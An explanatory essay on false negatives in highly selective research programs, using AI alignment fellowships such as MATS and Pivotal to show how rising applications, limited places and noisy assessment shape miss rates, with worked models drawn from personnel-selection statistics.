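# False negatives in selective research programs with many applicants

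## Selective research programs and the growth in applications

A selective research program gives a limited number of applicants money and supervision for a set period and rejects the rest. Examples include doctoral programs, many grant schemes, and the fellowships that train researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The better-known alignment fellowships now reject more than nine in ten applicants, and some of the people they reject would have done the work well. An applicant who meets a program's standard but is rejected is a *false negative*. Programs seldom learn who their false negatives were because they rarely keep track of the people they reject.

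### What the fellowships offer

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a nonprofit that runs fellowships in Berkeley and London. Its fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks working full-time on a research project under a mentor, who typically works at an AI company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, a government institute or an independent research group. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and a MATS research manager helps them plan their work and get past obstacles. MATS says its summer 2026 cohort, the largest up to then, had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it is offering $6,400 a month plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about three quarters of them continue into it.

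The AI company Anthropic runs a four-month program called the Anthropic Fellows Program. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with the mentor, aiming for a paper or other public result. Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Applicants don't need a doctorate, previous machine learning work or publications, which widens the pool but also means that selectors have to judge ability by something other than credentials.

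Many fellows stay in the field. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work at Anthropic full-time. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In an earlier count, MATS found that around 10% of alumni had co-founded an organization or research team. These figures cover only people who were admitted, and they don't show what rejected applicants went on to do or how many fellows would have ended up in the same jobs anyway.

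Places are limited mostly by the supply of supervision. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that mentorship is still the main bottleneck in AI safety. But 275 people had applied to mentor in the summer program, and MATS turned most of them away, including at least a hundred whom Kidd considered good enough. The number of places therefore depends partly on how selectively MATS chooses mentors.

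### From form to offer

MATS applicants first fill out a form. They pick one or more of seven research tracks, describe their background, write two answers of roughly 200 to 600 words, name two referees and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. A first screen removes applicants who clearly fall short. In the summer 2026 round, a large language model did this screening and then graded the remaining applications against written rubrics.

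The central assessments come next. On the Empirical track, which is for experimental work on AI models, applicants take one or two standardized tests of research taste and technical skill. The coding test lasts three to five hours. Those who pass apply to particular *streams*, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors read these applications, hold interviews and often set *work tests*, which are sample tasks from the job that the mentor grades. Kidd mentioned one mentor whose work test takes about ten hours. Each stream's mentors then rank the applicants they would like to work with, and a matching process combines those rankings with the applicants' preferences to decide the offers. For the January 2027 cohort, the form closed on September 6 and offers went out in November.

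Programs sensibly start with filters that take little effort and save mentors' time for last, but this means that most rejections are based on the least evidence. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, only 804 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 reached the mentors.

Other programs arrange the selection steps differently. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, starts with an application form that takes most people under an hour, followed by a short video interview, a work task from the mentor and a personal interview. In SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), which is part-time and remote, each project's mentor decides whom to accept.

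### Five measurements

The *selection ratio* is the number of places divided by the number of applicants. MATS made 126 offers to those 2,203 people, a ratio of 5.7%.

The *base rate* is the share of applicants who are qualified. If 440 of the 2,203 applicants could have done the work to the program's standard, the base rate would be 20%. Nobody knows the true figure, but there are hints that it is higher than the selection ratio. In an earlier forum comment, when MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of the people it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. SPAR's *Advice for applying* similarly says, "We can't take everyone who would be an excellent fit", but the passage is meant to console people after a rejection, so it is weak evidence about numbers.

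*Validity* is the correlation between a selection score and later performance, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. MATS (2026) found a correlation of about zero between fellows' scores on a commercial coding test and their mentors' later ratings of them.

*Reliability* is how closely two independent assessments of the same application agree. It is high if two mentors who read the same hundred applications rank them in nearly the same order, and close to zero if their rankings are unrelated.

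MATS found that the same coding test predicted admission with an *AUC* (area under the curve) of 0.70 to 0.78. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here, a random applicant whom the mentors wanted had a higher coding score than a random applicant whom they did not want at least 70% of the time. A score can therefore predict whom a program picks without predicting how well those people then do.

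### How far applications have risen

MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* has the most detailed public series, with counts of completed applications for five cohorts. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Cohort | Season | Completed applications | Change from previous cohort | Change from same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Summer 2024 | 1,184 | | |
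| 7.0 | Winter 2025 | 878 | −26% | |
| 8.0 | Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +66% | +23% |
| 9.0 | Winter 2026 | 1,296 | −11% | +48% |
| 10.0 | Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +71% | +52% |

Applications have risen, but unevenly. Both winter rounds drew fewer applicants than the summer rounds before them, so the growth rate from winter 2025 to summer 2026 mostly reflects the season. Between summer 2024 and summer 2026, the number of applicants grew by a factor of about 1.37 a year. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd gave a faster rate of 1.8 times a year. Both figures can be right, because growth seems to have been faster earlier on. The Longterm Wiki lists 461 applicants for summer 2023, and an increase from 461 to 1,454 in two years is a factor of about 1.8 a year.

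Acceptance rates have fallen over the same period. Replying to a critic under that post, Kidd put the MATS rate at 33% in summer 2022, the first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure is a share of everyone who entered the first stage. Kidd put the rate at about 7% among people who completed every stage.

The choice of denominator affects both the growth in applications and the change in the acceptance rate. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows, which is 6.7% of the 1,454 applicants in the table, so the table appears to count only people who finished their applications that year. A rate of 4.3% implies that about 2,280 people started one. But the figure for summer 2026 looks like a count of everyone who submitted the first form. If so, the number of people who started an application hardly changed between the two summers, and much of the 52% increase comes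 from a change in what MATS counted. The acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 5.7% if the 2025 rate is based on everyone who started, but fell from 6.7% to 5.7% if it is based only on those who finished. The long fall from 33% holds in both cases, but the rate may not have fallen in the most recent year.

The number of places has also grown, so more applications do not necessarily mean lower acceptance rates. A commenter on Pivotal's post *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* made a rough guess that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed about constant for two years because capacity grew along with interest. The commenter's example was Pivotal, which went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS grew from 60 fellows in summer 2023 to 98 in summer 2025 and 120 in summer 2026, and has since moved to three cohorts a year.

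Figures from other programs are less complete. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) puts Pivotal's acceptance rate at around 3% and the range for similar programs at 1% to 5%. With about 25 fellows in a cohort, a 3% rate implies roughly 800 applicants. SPAR is easier to enter. It has reported 1,500 applications for a round it did not name, and Kidd put its late 2025 intake at about 300 people. If both figures describe the same round, the acceptance rate was about 20%. Competition can also vary widely within a program. In SPAR's fall 2025 round, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five.

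These counts can include the same person more than once. Applicants often try several fellowships in the same season, and SPAR encourages them to apply to many of its projects at once. If the same thousand people each sent out twice as many applications, programs would report many more applications and lower acceptance rates, even though the supply of talent had not changed. Applying has also become easier. MATS and Pivotal shortened their forms in 2026, and AI writing tools have reduced the effort further.

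University applications are rising as well, though more slowly. Chalmers, a technical university in Sweden, had 13,291 external applicants to its master's programs for one autumn semester, 13% more than the year before, while applications across all Swedish institutions rose 9%. An admissions office can handle growth of that size by hiring a few more readers. Keeping up is harder for a fellowship whose applicant pool grows by half in a year and whose mentors, who have other jobs, make the final decisions.

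### Harder to enter, or worse at choosing?

Kidd gave the acceptance figures during an argument with a critic about how growth had affected the program. Kidd had written that "the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now", and cited increases in mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. The critic thought the median participant had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. On this view, a falling acceptance rate was not reassuring, because it would also fall if more and more people were learning to look good to the selectors.

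In a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though they said the fourth had more very weak people as well as more very impressive ones. Another commenter suggested that this could happen without any failure of selection, because the first cohorts drew on a backlog of people who had cared about AI safety for years. Once those people had been through the program, later pools were bound to contain a smaller share of them.

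Part of this dispute is about what "good" means. Kidd was mostly defending fellows' ability to do research, which many of the mentors want. The critic cared more about whether fellows understood why AI might be an existential risk and could think about strategy. A program can get better at finding capable researchers and still end up with fewer people who understand the risk and can think about strategy.

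Even if everyone agreed on the standard, growth in applications could affect a program in two different ways. Take a program with 100 places and perfect judgment. If 200 qualified people apply, it rejects 100 of them; if 400 apply, it rejects 300. The program is then harder to enter but no worse at choosing, since every place still goes to someone who deserves it. Now suppose instead that the number of applications doubles while the hours available for reading them stay the same. Each application gets half the attention, and the program may start accepting some weaker applicants and rejecting stronger ones. The acceptance rate could fall by the same amount in both cases, and rejected applicants would have the same experience, so neither can show whether a program has become worse at finding good people or only harder to enter.

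## What counts as a false negative

Hiring textbooks classify applicants by the employer's decision and by how each person would perform if hired. A false negative is someone who was rejected but would have performed well, and a false positive is someone who was hired but then failed. eCampusOntario's *The Importance of Selection Decisions* calls a false positive "a costly error" and a false negative "a missed opportunity". Whether a program has become worse at choosing applicants, or only harder to enter, depends on how the people it rejects would have done.

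The table describes a hypothetical program about the size of MATS in summer 2026, with 2,200 applicants and 120 places. In this example, 500 of the applicants are qualified and 90 of those get in. The 500 and the 90 are invented, and the rest of the table follows from them and the real totals.

| | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 90 (true positives) | 410 (false negatives) | 500 |
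| Not qualified | 30 (false positives) | 1,670 (true negatives) | 1,700 |
| Total | 120 | 2,080 | 2,200 |

The *miss rate*, which statisticians call the false negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the program rejects. Here it is 410 out of 500, or 82%. It is easy to confuse with the share of rejected applicants who were qualified, which is 410 out of 2,080, or 20%, because both count the same 410 people. A qualified applicant has an 82% chance of being rejected, but someone who knows only that they were rejected has a 20% chance of having been qualified.

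Employers often judge a selection method without looking at the miss rate. Lecture notes from the University of Oklahoma define a test's usefulness as the success rate among people hired minus the base rate. The invented program does well by that measure, since 75% of its fellows are qualified compared with 23% of its applicants, but it still misses more than four in five qualified applicants.

### Not enough places, or the wrong choice

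Most of those misses would happen even if the program never made a mistake. If it gave all 120 places to qualified people, it would still reject the other 380 qualified applicants, a miss rate of 76%. In general, if Q qualified people compete for k places and Q is larger than k, the miss rate is at least 1 − k/Q.

The program's actual miss rate is six percentage points above that minimum. No selector could have avoided 380 of the 410 misses, but the other 30 happened because 30 places went to people who weren't qualified.

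A *capacity miss* is a qualified applicant whom the program rejects because there are more qualified applicants than places. An *error miss* is a qualified applicant who loses a place because the assessment ranked a weaker applicant higher. A perfect selector would have admitted the second applicant but not the first. The program in the table has made at least 30 error misses, and possibly more, because it may also have picked weaker qualified applicants over stronger ones. If 40 of its 90 qualified fellows were outside the true top 120, it made 70 error misses and 340 capacity misses. The total is still 410, so the miss rate alone doesn't show how many misses were of each kind.

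The French Academy has 40 seats. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote of a "41st chair" for people as talented as its members who never got in, including Descartes, Molière, Rousseau and Proust. He blamed some of these exclusions on bad judgment but most on the fixed number of seats. According to Merton, the Nobel committees very rarely honor poor work but leave out many scientists who deserve the prize. An institution can therefore have almost no false positives and a great many false negatives.

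Better judgment can matter more in other pools. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software for standard selection formulas, works through a case where half the applicants are qualified and a fifth are admitted. A selection score needs a validity of 0.36 for 70% of those admitted to be qualified. The program then misses 72% of the qualified applicants, while a perfect selector would miss 60%.

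The Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, reported both kinds of miss. It received more than 700 applications for its first cohort. Jacob, one of its organizers, wrote in *Lateral Workshop applications* that it had no room for some top candidates and that reviewers had surely misread a handful of others. The organizers expanded the workshop after seeing how good the pool was, so capacity is partly a choice.

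Programs can identify many of their own capacity misses. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* distinguishes applicants whom at least one stream ranked from those who received an offer, since only offers depend on cohort size. Applicants who were ranked but got no offer are plausible capacity misses. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) similarly describes "near misses", who would have been a good fit if there had been room, and notes that some programs send them a different rejection letter. Error misses are much harder to list, because a reviewer who knew that an applicant was underrated would have scored them higher.

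### Three standards for "qualified"

All these counts depend on where the 500 came from. One approach is to set a fixed bar and call an applicant qualified if they could do the fellowship's work to the standard its mentors expect. The number of qualified people can then rise or fall with the pool. Where to set the bar is a matter of judgment, though. In *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, a 1984 review for the US Air Force, Roach points out that dividing workers into successes and failures requires an arbitrary line and throws away information about how good each person is.

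A program could instead call the best k people in the pool qualified, where k is the number of places. This removes capacity misses, because there are exactly as many qualified people as places. Every false negative is an error miss, and each one has a matching false positive. With 120 places, the 121st-best applicant is not a false negative even if they would have been an excellent fellow. In a weak year, a poor applicant could count as qualified.

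A third possibility is to look for the applicants who would gain most from a place, by comparing what they would do with and without it. Jacob said the Lateral Workshop did some of this, passing over a few promising applicants in favor of people it thought it could help more. The gain can be to the applicant or to the field, and the two don't always coincide.

A strong researcher might do the same alignment work without the fellowship. Rejecting them is a false negative under a fixed bar, and also under the best-k standard if they are near the top of the pool. If the standard is how much the fellowship adds, rejecting them may be the right decision, since the field loses little and someone else gets the mentor.

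Late developers are harder to classify. Suppose an applicant can't yet do the work but becomes an excellent researcher five years later. Their later success does not show that the program misjudged them, because they were below the bar when they applied. Rejecting them would be a false negative only if the program had set out to find people with long-run potential. Under the gain standard, it depends on whether a place in the program would have made them good sooner.

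Suppose an applicant who was above the bar gives up on the field after being rejected. The rejection was a false negative, and if a place would have kept them in the field, admitting them would have made a large difference. But anyone who looked only at their later career would see no alignment research and conclude that the program was right to reject them.

There is some evidence that rejection can keep people from getting involved later, but it doesn't show how often this happens. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that the student group knew of about three rejected applicants who later became involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed its fellowship. The group suspected that the fellowship drew people in and that rejection put people off. In *On revolutionary love in AI safety*, a student organizer describes a sister who was refused a careers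 advising call and had nothing more to do with the effective altruism movement.

Even rejected applicants who persist can fall behind. Merton observed that scientists can turn recognition into better facilities for their next work. *Who sits in the 41st chair?* (Weingart, 2016) argues that when prestige accumulates like this and jobs are scarce, academia can't be a meritocracy even if the people running it want one. If a fellowship gives its fellows a mentor, computing power and a well-known name, two equally good applicants on either side of the cutoff may have very different careers.

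The fixed bar is the most practical basis for a miss rate because it doesn't require guessing what each applicant would do without a place, and it counts qualified applicants who were rejected only because the program was full. "Qualified" therefore means able, at the time of applying, to do the program's work to its standard.

### Is a bad admission worse than a missed one?

Many employers accept a high miss rate on purpose. The programmer Joel Spolsky gave a blunt defense of this in *The Guerrilla Guide to Interviewing (version 3.0)* (2006), on the blog Joel on Software. With one unstated premise added at the start, the argument runs:

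1. Interviewers make mistakes, and a stricter rule means fewer bad hires but more good candidates turned away.
2. A bad hire is expensive, because colleagues have to fix the person's work and good employees become demoralized.
3. The mistake is hard to undo. Firing someone can take months.
4. Good candidates who are turned down will get other offers, so rejection does them little harm.
5. The employer can find someone else. Spolsky tells interviewers to "pretend that you've got 900 more people lined up outside the door".

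So an employer in doubt should reject. Spolsky would turn down a candidate if two out of six interviewers had doubts.

How sure a program should be before accepting an applicant depends on the relative harm of admitting someone who would fail and rejecting someone who would succeed. If p is the applicant's chance of success, accepting them is worthwhile when p/(1 − p) is greater than the harm of a bad admission divided by the harm of a missed one. If a bad admission is nine times as harmful, the program should be at least 90% sure the applicant would succeed. If the two errors are equally harmful, it only needs to be more than 50% sure.

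Curtis (1967), in *The Application of Decision Theory and Scaling Methods to Selection Test Evaluation*, ran this calculation backwards for US Navy technical schools. Recruits who scored right at the cutoff had a 62% chance of graduating at one school and a 99% chance at another. If the Navy had set both cutoffs correctly, a wrong acceptance was about 1.6 times as bad as a wrong rejection at the first school and 99 times as bad at the second. The second figure is hard to believe, because supervisors who trained that school's failures on the job thought an average one was worth 73% as much to the Navy as a graduate. The cutoff may have been too high, or the Navy may have had other uses for the recruits.

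Curtis also argued that missed recruits can sometimes be tolerated, because losing one matters less when suitable people are plentiful and the Navy needs few of them. He proposed a formula for this, which he called arbitrary but reasonable. If 80% of recruits would be satisfactory and the Navy needs 10%, a wrong rejection loses 28% of a satisfactory recruit's value. If only 20% would be satisfactory, the loss is 82%. For the invented fellowship, with 23% of applicants qualified and places for about 5%, the loss is 79%.

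Fellowships differ from Spolsky's employer in several ways. First, they usually fill all their places. A full program can't reduce false positives by accepting more false negatives, because each unqualified fellow takes a place that a qualified applicant could have had. Being strict helps only if the program is prepared to leave places empty. Otherwise it has to rank applicants, which often means choosing between a safe applicant and a risky one who might turn out much better.

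Strict interviewing may not even keep bad hires out. Steve Yegge, in *The Last Technical Interview* (2026), says technology companies still hire many unqualified people and turn away qualified ones, despite trying for years to raise their standards. Jeff Atwood, who founded Stack Overflow with Spolsky, objected in *We Hire the Best, Just Like Everyone Else* that employers who demand complete confidence reject people on thin evidence. Interviewers also tend to feel surer about candidates who resemble them, so the extra false negatives are likely to be people from unfamiliar backgrounds.

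A fellowship is also short, so a program that admits the wrong person doesn't have to fire them. In summer 2026, MATS budgeted $27,000 per fellow for the stipend and computing. A bad admission costs roughly that much plus living expenses, and takes some of a mentor's time. Atwood recommends that employers similarly use a paid trial, like the three to eight weeks of part-time contract work that the software company Automattic required of finalists. But a bad admission can have effects beyond the first 12 weeks. Most MATS fellows continue into an extension, and an alignment program could do lasting harm if it trained someone who went on to speed up the development of dangerous AI.

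Spolsky's claim that good candidates will be fine elsewhere is weaker here too. Similar fellowships also reject most of their applicants, and if they rely on similar evidence, they may misjudge the same people.

The objection from exceptional people is about how much is lost in each miss. A recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism argued in *Hiring a couple of lessons* that false negatives matter more when the pool is small and the best candidate would achieve far more than a typical one. Suppose that 10 of the 500 qualified applicants would each accomplish as much as 50 ordinary fellows. Together they would account for about half of everything the 500 could do. They would easily fit into 120 places, so rejecting any of them would be an error miss, and rejecting five would lose about as much work as two cohorts of ordinary fellows would do.

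This is a good reason to take chances on unusual applicants, provided that selectors can see some sign of who those exceptional ten might be. The recruiter fully agreed with a commenter who took the usual view that false negatives do less harm than false positives in hiring, and explained that the point had been to weigh false negatives more carefully against things like speed.

Mentors' time can be a reason for or against strict selection. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week spends at least 12 hours on them over the summer, and most of that time is wasted if the fellow can't do the work. But careful selection also takes mentors' time. Spending ten more minutes on each of 600 finalists would take 100 hours, about what mentors spend meeting eight or nine fellows. Preventing nine bad admissions would save enough meeting time to make up for the extra reading, and fewer would be enough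 if the people admitted instead did valuable research.

The person deciding may not face the same consequences as the program. *Type I, II Errors in Recruiting* describes a recruiter who is 80% sure a candidate is good but will be fired if the hire goes badly. For the company, rejecting the candidate makes sense only if a bad hire would do more than four times as much harm as missing a good one. The recruiter still has a strong incentive to reject, since they can discard the résumé and move on to the next applicant. Mentors have a milder version of this incentive, because a weak fellow takes up their summer, but they may never hear about the good work of someone they turned down.

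## How more applicants change the miss rate

When applications to a program double and the number of places stays the same, there are half as many places per applicant. The share of applicants who are qualified may also rise or fall, and readers may have less time for each file. The files may be less informative too, for instance because people apply to more programs and put less work into each application, or because they use AI tools to write part of it.

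The shortage of places adds capacity misses. The other three changes affect how often the program picks the wrong person, and they need different remedies. Hiring more readers gives each file more attention, but it doesn't help much if the file no longer contains the evidence readers need.

### A screen followed by a random draw

A hypothetical program with 50 places screens every applicant, then fills its places at random from those who pass. The screen passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones.

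In case (a), 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are qualified. The screen passes 80 of the qualified applicants and 180 of the other 900. Qualified people make up 31% of the 260 who pass, so they get about 15 of the 50 places. The other three cases all have 2,000 applicants.

| Case | Applicants | Qualified | Screen is right | Pass | Qualified people admitted | Capacity misses | Error misses | Miss rate |
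|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 260 | 15 | 50 | 35 | 85% |
| (b) | 2,000 | 200 | 80% | 520 | 15 | 150 | 35 | 92% |
| (c) | 2,000 | 100 | 80% | 460 | 9 | 50 | 41 | 91% |
| (d) | 2,000 | 100 | 70% | 640 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 95% |

In case (b), the pool doubles but the mix stays the same. The cohort is no worse, since about 15 of the fellows are still qualified. The miss rate rises from 85% to 92% only because twice as many qualified people are competing for the same places. All the extra misses are capacity misses, and the program could prevent them only by adding places.

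In case (c), all the additional applicants are unqualified. The screen wrongly passes 200 of them, and they crowd out qualified people in the draw. The miss rate is about the same as in (b), but the additional misses are all error misses, and the number of qualified fellows falls from 15 to 9. To bring that number back to 15, the screen would have to be right about 89% of the time.

Case (d) adds a less accurate screen, which could result from hurried reading, less informative files or both. Only about 5 of the 50 fellows are now qualified.

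The acceptance rate is 2.5% in (b), (c) and (d), so it is a poor guide to how well the program is choosing, and the miss rate is not much better. Suppose the program becomes well known and attracts stronger people, so that 400 of the 2,000 applicants are qualified and the screen is still right 80% of the time. About 25 qualified people get in, five times as many as in (d), but the program still misses 94% of the qualified applicants, compared with 95% in (d).

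The reason is that the quality of the cohort and the miss rate depend on different things. If b is the base rate and s is the share of people the screen gets right, the share of fellows who are qualified is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)(1 − s)).

The total number of applicants doesn't appear in this formula. It affects only the miss rate.

### Ranking the applicants

A random draw among everyone who passes is wasteful when 460 people pass and there are 50 places. Most programs would rank the 460 and take the top of the list, which in effect raises the bar as the pool grows. A second model captures this by treating quality as a matter of degree:

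score = r × quality + noise

Here r is the validity of the assessment. Quality is measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, and the noise is scaled so that scores have a standard deviation of 1 as well. If the program admits the top fraction q of scores, then

mean quality of those admitted = r × i(q)

where i(q), the *selection intensity*, is how far the average score of the admitted applicants is above the average score of the pool. It equals the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by q. Multiplying by r allows for luck: with a validity of 0.50, someone who scores two standard deviations above average is, on average, only one standard deviation better than the pool.

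personnelSelectionUtility's *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to hiring calculations, credits this model to Naylor and Shine (1965). Animal and plant breeders use much the same equation to work out how far a trait will shift if they breed only from the top few percent. Walsh (2020), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, a set of lecture notes on breeding, gives these values:

| Share selected | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
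|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection intensity | 0.798 | 1.400 | 1.755 | 2.063 | 2.665 | 2.892 |

Suppose a program with a validity of 0.50 admits 10% of its applicants. Its fellows are on average 0.50 × 1.755 = 0.88 standard deviations better than the pool. If the pool doubles and the mix of applicants stays the same, the program admits 5%, and the figure rises to 1.03. The new cohort would be better than the old one unless faster reading reduced validity by more than about 15%, to below about 0.43.

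Doubling the number of applicants makes up for a smaller loss of validity as a program becomes more selective. Going from a 20% acceptance rate to 10% makes up for a 20% loss, but going from 1% to 0.5% makes up for only 8%. A program that already rejects almost everyone gains little from another doubling, and can easily lose more by reading the files less carefully.

Estimates of what an employer saves by testing applicants show the same diminishing returns. In 1979, Schmidt and colleagues estimated what the US government would gain by choosing computer programmers with an aptitude test instead of at random. personnelSelectionUtility's *Reproducing canonical examples from the literature* recalculates their figures for 618 hires a year. Halving the share of applicants hired, from 80% to 40%, raises the first-year gain from $1.7 million to $4.7 million. Halving it from 10% to 5% raises the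 gain from $8.6 million to $10.1 million, an increase of 18%. The dollar amounts are best treated as upper limits, because few employers hire at random and the calculation assumes a very high validity of 0.76.

If a test has zero validity, using it on more applicants doesn't improve the selection. As Walsh tells breeders, "One can get lots of selection but no response." If MATS's commercial coding test were as uninformative about all applicants as it was about fellows, choosing the top 1% of scorers would produce no better fellows, by the mentors' standard, than choosing at random.

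### If the new applicants are different

The ranking model is based on the assumptions that quality and noise follow normal distributions and that the new applicants are as good on average as the old ones, but either assumption could be wrong.

Performance is often more unequal than a normal distribution implies. The *canonical examples* guide describes a study by Holling (1998) of German sales agents, whose sales looked normally distributed only after Holling removed four outliers. Including them raised the estimated value of better selection by 88%. If research ability is similarly unequal, the average in the formula is a poor guide to whether a cohort includes the few exceptional people who may matter most.

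The assumption that a larger pool has the same mix of applicants matters more for growth. Suppose a program has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, and its assessment has a validity of 0.50. Another 1,000 people apply who are one standard deviation weaker on average, and the assessment is as noisy as before. About 26 of the newcomers get in, and they are much weaker on average than the other 74 fellows. The cohort's average falls from 0.88 to 0.74 standard deviations above the original pool's average. The larger pool would improve the cohort only if the newcomers were, on average, no more than a little over a third of a standard deviation weaker.

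Ranking applicants therefore only partly protects against a weaker pool. A thousand more weak applicants would not affect who is selected if scores were perfect, but when scores are noisy, each of them has a chance of scoring well by luck and displacing a stronger applicant.

When applications double only because the same people apply to more programs, the miss rate across all programs may not rise. If 1,000 people split evenly between two fellowships one year and all apply to both the next, someone whom one program wrongly rejects can still get into the other, so the share of qualified people who get into neither could even fall.

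Each program would lose some of its preferred applicants to the other, though, and the strongest people are likely to have the most offers. The *canonical examples* guide gives an example based on a 1986 paper by Murphy, in which an employer makes offers to the top 20% of applicants and 30% of them decline. If refusals are unrelated to scores, those who accept average 1.40 standard deviations above the pool. If high scorers are somewhat more likely to decline, with a correlation of −0.20 between score and acceptance, the average drops to 1.30, and the selection ratio overstates how selective the program is.

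### The Taylor-Russell tables

Calculating the miss rate requires a ranking model with a bar that separates qualified applicants from the rest. A cohort's mean quality and selection intensity are not enough. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell added such a bar in 1939, in a set of tables that employers could use to decide whether a test was worth giving.

Each applicant is a dot on a chart, with test score on the horizontal axis and job performance on the vertical axis. The dots form a rough oval, which is narrower when the test has higher validity. A vertical line marks the score needed to get in, and a horizontal line marks satisfactory performance. The dots to the right of the vertical line are the new hires, and the tables give the share of them that will be above the horizontal line. An employer finds this share by looking up the base rate, the selection ratio and the validity.

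O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables* reprints some of the entries for a base rate of 5%. With a validity of zero, 5% of hires are satisfactory at every selection ratio, as if the employer had hired at random. The second column below gives the entries for a weak test, with a validity of 0.15. The third column is not in the original tables. It is calculated by multiplying the selection ratio by the share satisfactory, dividing by the base rate and subtracting the result from one.

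| Selection ratio | Satisfactory hires | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 72% |
| 10% | 8% | 84% |
| 5% | 9% | 91% |

Each row of the table has twice as many applicants as the row above it. With each doubling, the people hired are slightly better, but the employer misses a larger share of the good applicants. The 1939 tables show only the improvement. *A Taylor-Russell Function for Multiple Predictors* (Waller, 2023) describes software that also gives the probability that a qualified person will be hired, which is one minus the miss rate.

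The difference is clearer with a stronger assessment. Suppose a program has 100 places, its assessment has a validity of 0.50, and 20% of applicants are qualified. With 1,000 applicants, the same formula gives about 51 qualified fellows and a miss rate of 74%. With 2,000 applicants and the same share qualified, it gives about 58 qualified fellows and a miss rate of 85%. Selection improves in one respect, since 42 places go to unqualified people instead of 49, but the program rejects about 342 qualified applicants, up from about 149.

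If validity fell to 0.43 as the pool doubled, the cohort would again have about 51 qualified fellows, and the miss rate would be 87%. The larger pool alone raises the miss rate from 74% to 85%, and the loss of accuracy adds only two more points, so most of the increase would not reflect how accurately readers judge applicants.

A cohort can improve while the miss rate rises. Kidd's evidence that MATS fellows have been getting better is compatible with MATS rejecting a growing share of the applicants who could have done the work. A program that studies only its own fellows could see steady improvement for years without noticing that its miss rate was rising.

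Anyone who applies these tables to a fellowship has to be careful about the base rate. O'Reilly and the hiring textbook *Usefulness of Selection Devices* both define it as the share of *present employees* who are satisfactory. That share is a reasonable stand-in for applicants if the employer hired more or less at random before introducing the test. But fellows have already passed a strict selection process, so their success rate would probably overstate the share of applicants who are qualified.

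Fellowships also use several stages, but the original tables cover only a single score. In 1977, Thomas, Owen and Gunst extended the method to applicants who must pass all of several tests. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* reproduces their example, in which 60% of applicants are qualified and each of two tests has a validity of 0.70. When half the applicants pass both tests, 87% of those admitted are qualified and the miss rate is 28%. When the cutoffs rise until only a fifth pass both, 97% are qualified and the miss rate is 68%. A perfect selector with the same number of places would still miss 67% of the qualified applicants, so almost all the misses at the higher cutoffs come from the shortage of places.

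Adding hurdles can make a large number of applications easier to handle, but it can also waste information, because an applicant who narrowly fails the first test is rejected however well they would have done on the others. Ock and Oswald (2018) found that adding all the scores together selects better performers than separate hurdles do, and that the advantage is largest when few applicants get in. The *canonical examples* guide simulated this with four assessments and a target of admitting 10%. People chosen on their total score were 1.05 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.75 for those who cleared four separate hurdles. This overstates the difference, because the hurdles let through 16% of applicants instead of 10%. Ock and Oswald also pointed out that hurdles can still be worthwhile if they save enough money, since giving everyone every assessment is expensive.

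### When one newcomer changes other people's results

The models so far cover how many people a program misses. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, looked at which people get in or lose out when the pool changes and the program's rule doesn't. They started from the premise that each decision depends on who else applied. A program may therefore reject an application this year that it would have accepted last year, even though nobody has made a mistake.

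The paper describes selection rules by two properties. *Stability* is about how many existing applicants' results can change when one more person applies. A rule is 1-unstable if at most one result can change, and 5-unstable if at most five can. *Variability* is the number of different admitted applicants who could lose their place to a newcomer, depending on who the newcomer is.

A school that admits the students with the highest grades is 1-unstable and has a variability of 1, because a strong newcomer always displaces the admitted student with the lowest grades. If the school instead fills half its places by English scores and half by math scores, a newcomer still displaces only one student, but it could be either of two, so the variability is 2.

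Rules designed to build a balanced group can be much less stable. Dong and colleagues imagine a music program that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists. Too few cellists apply, so the program rejects some violinists and gives the spare places to bass players. If one more cellist applies, the program admits that cellist and a violinist it had rejected, and drops two bass players, so three existing applicants get a different result.

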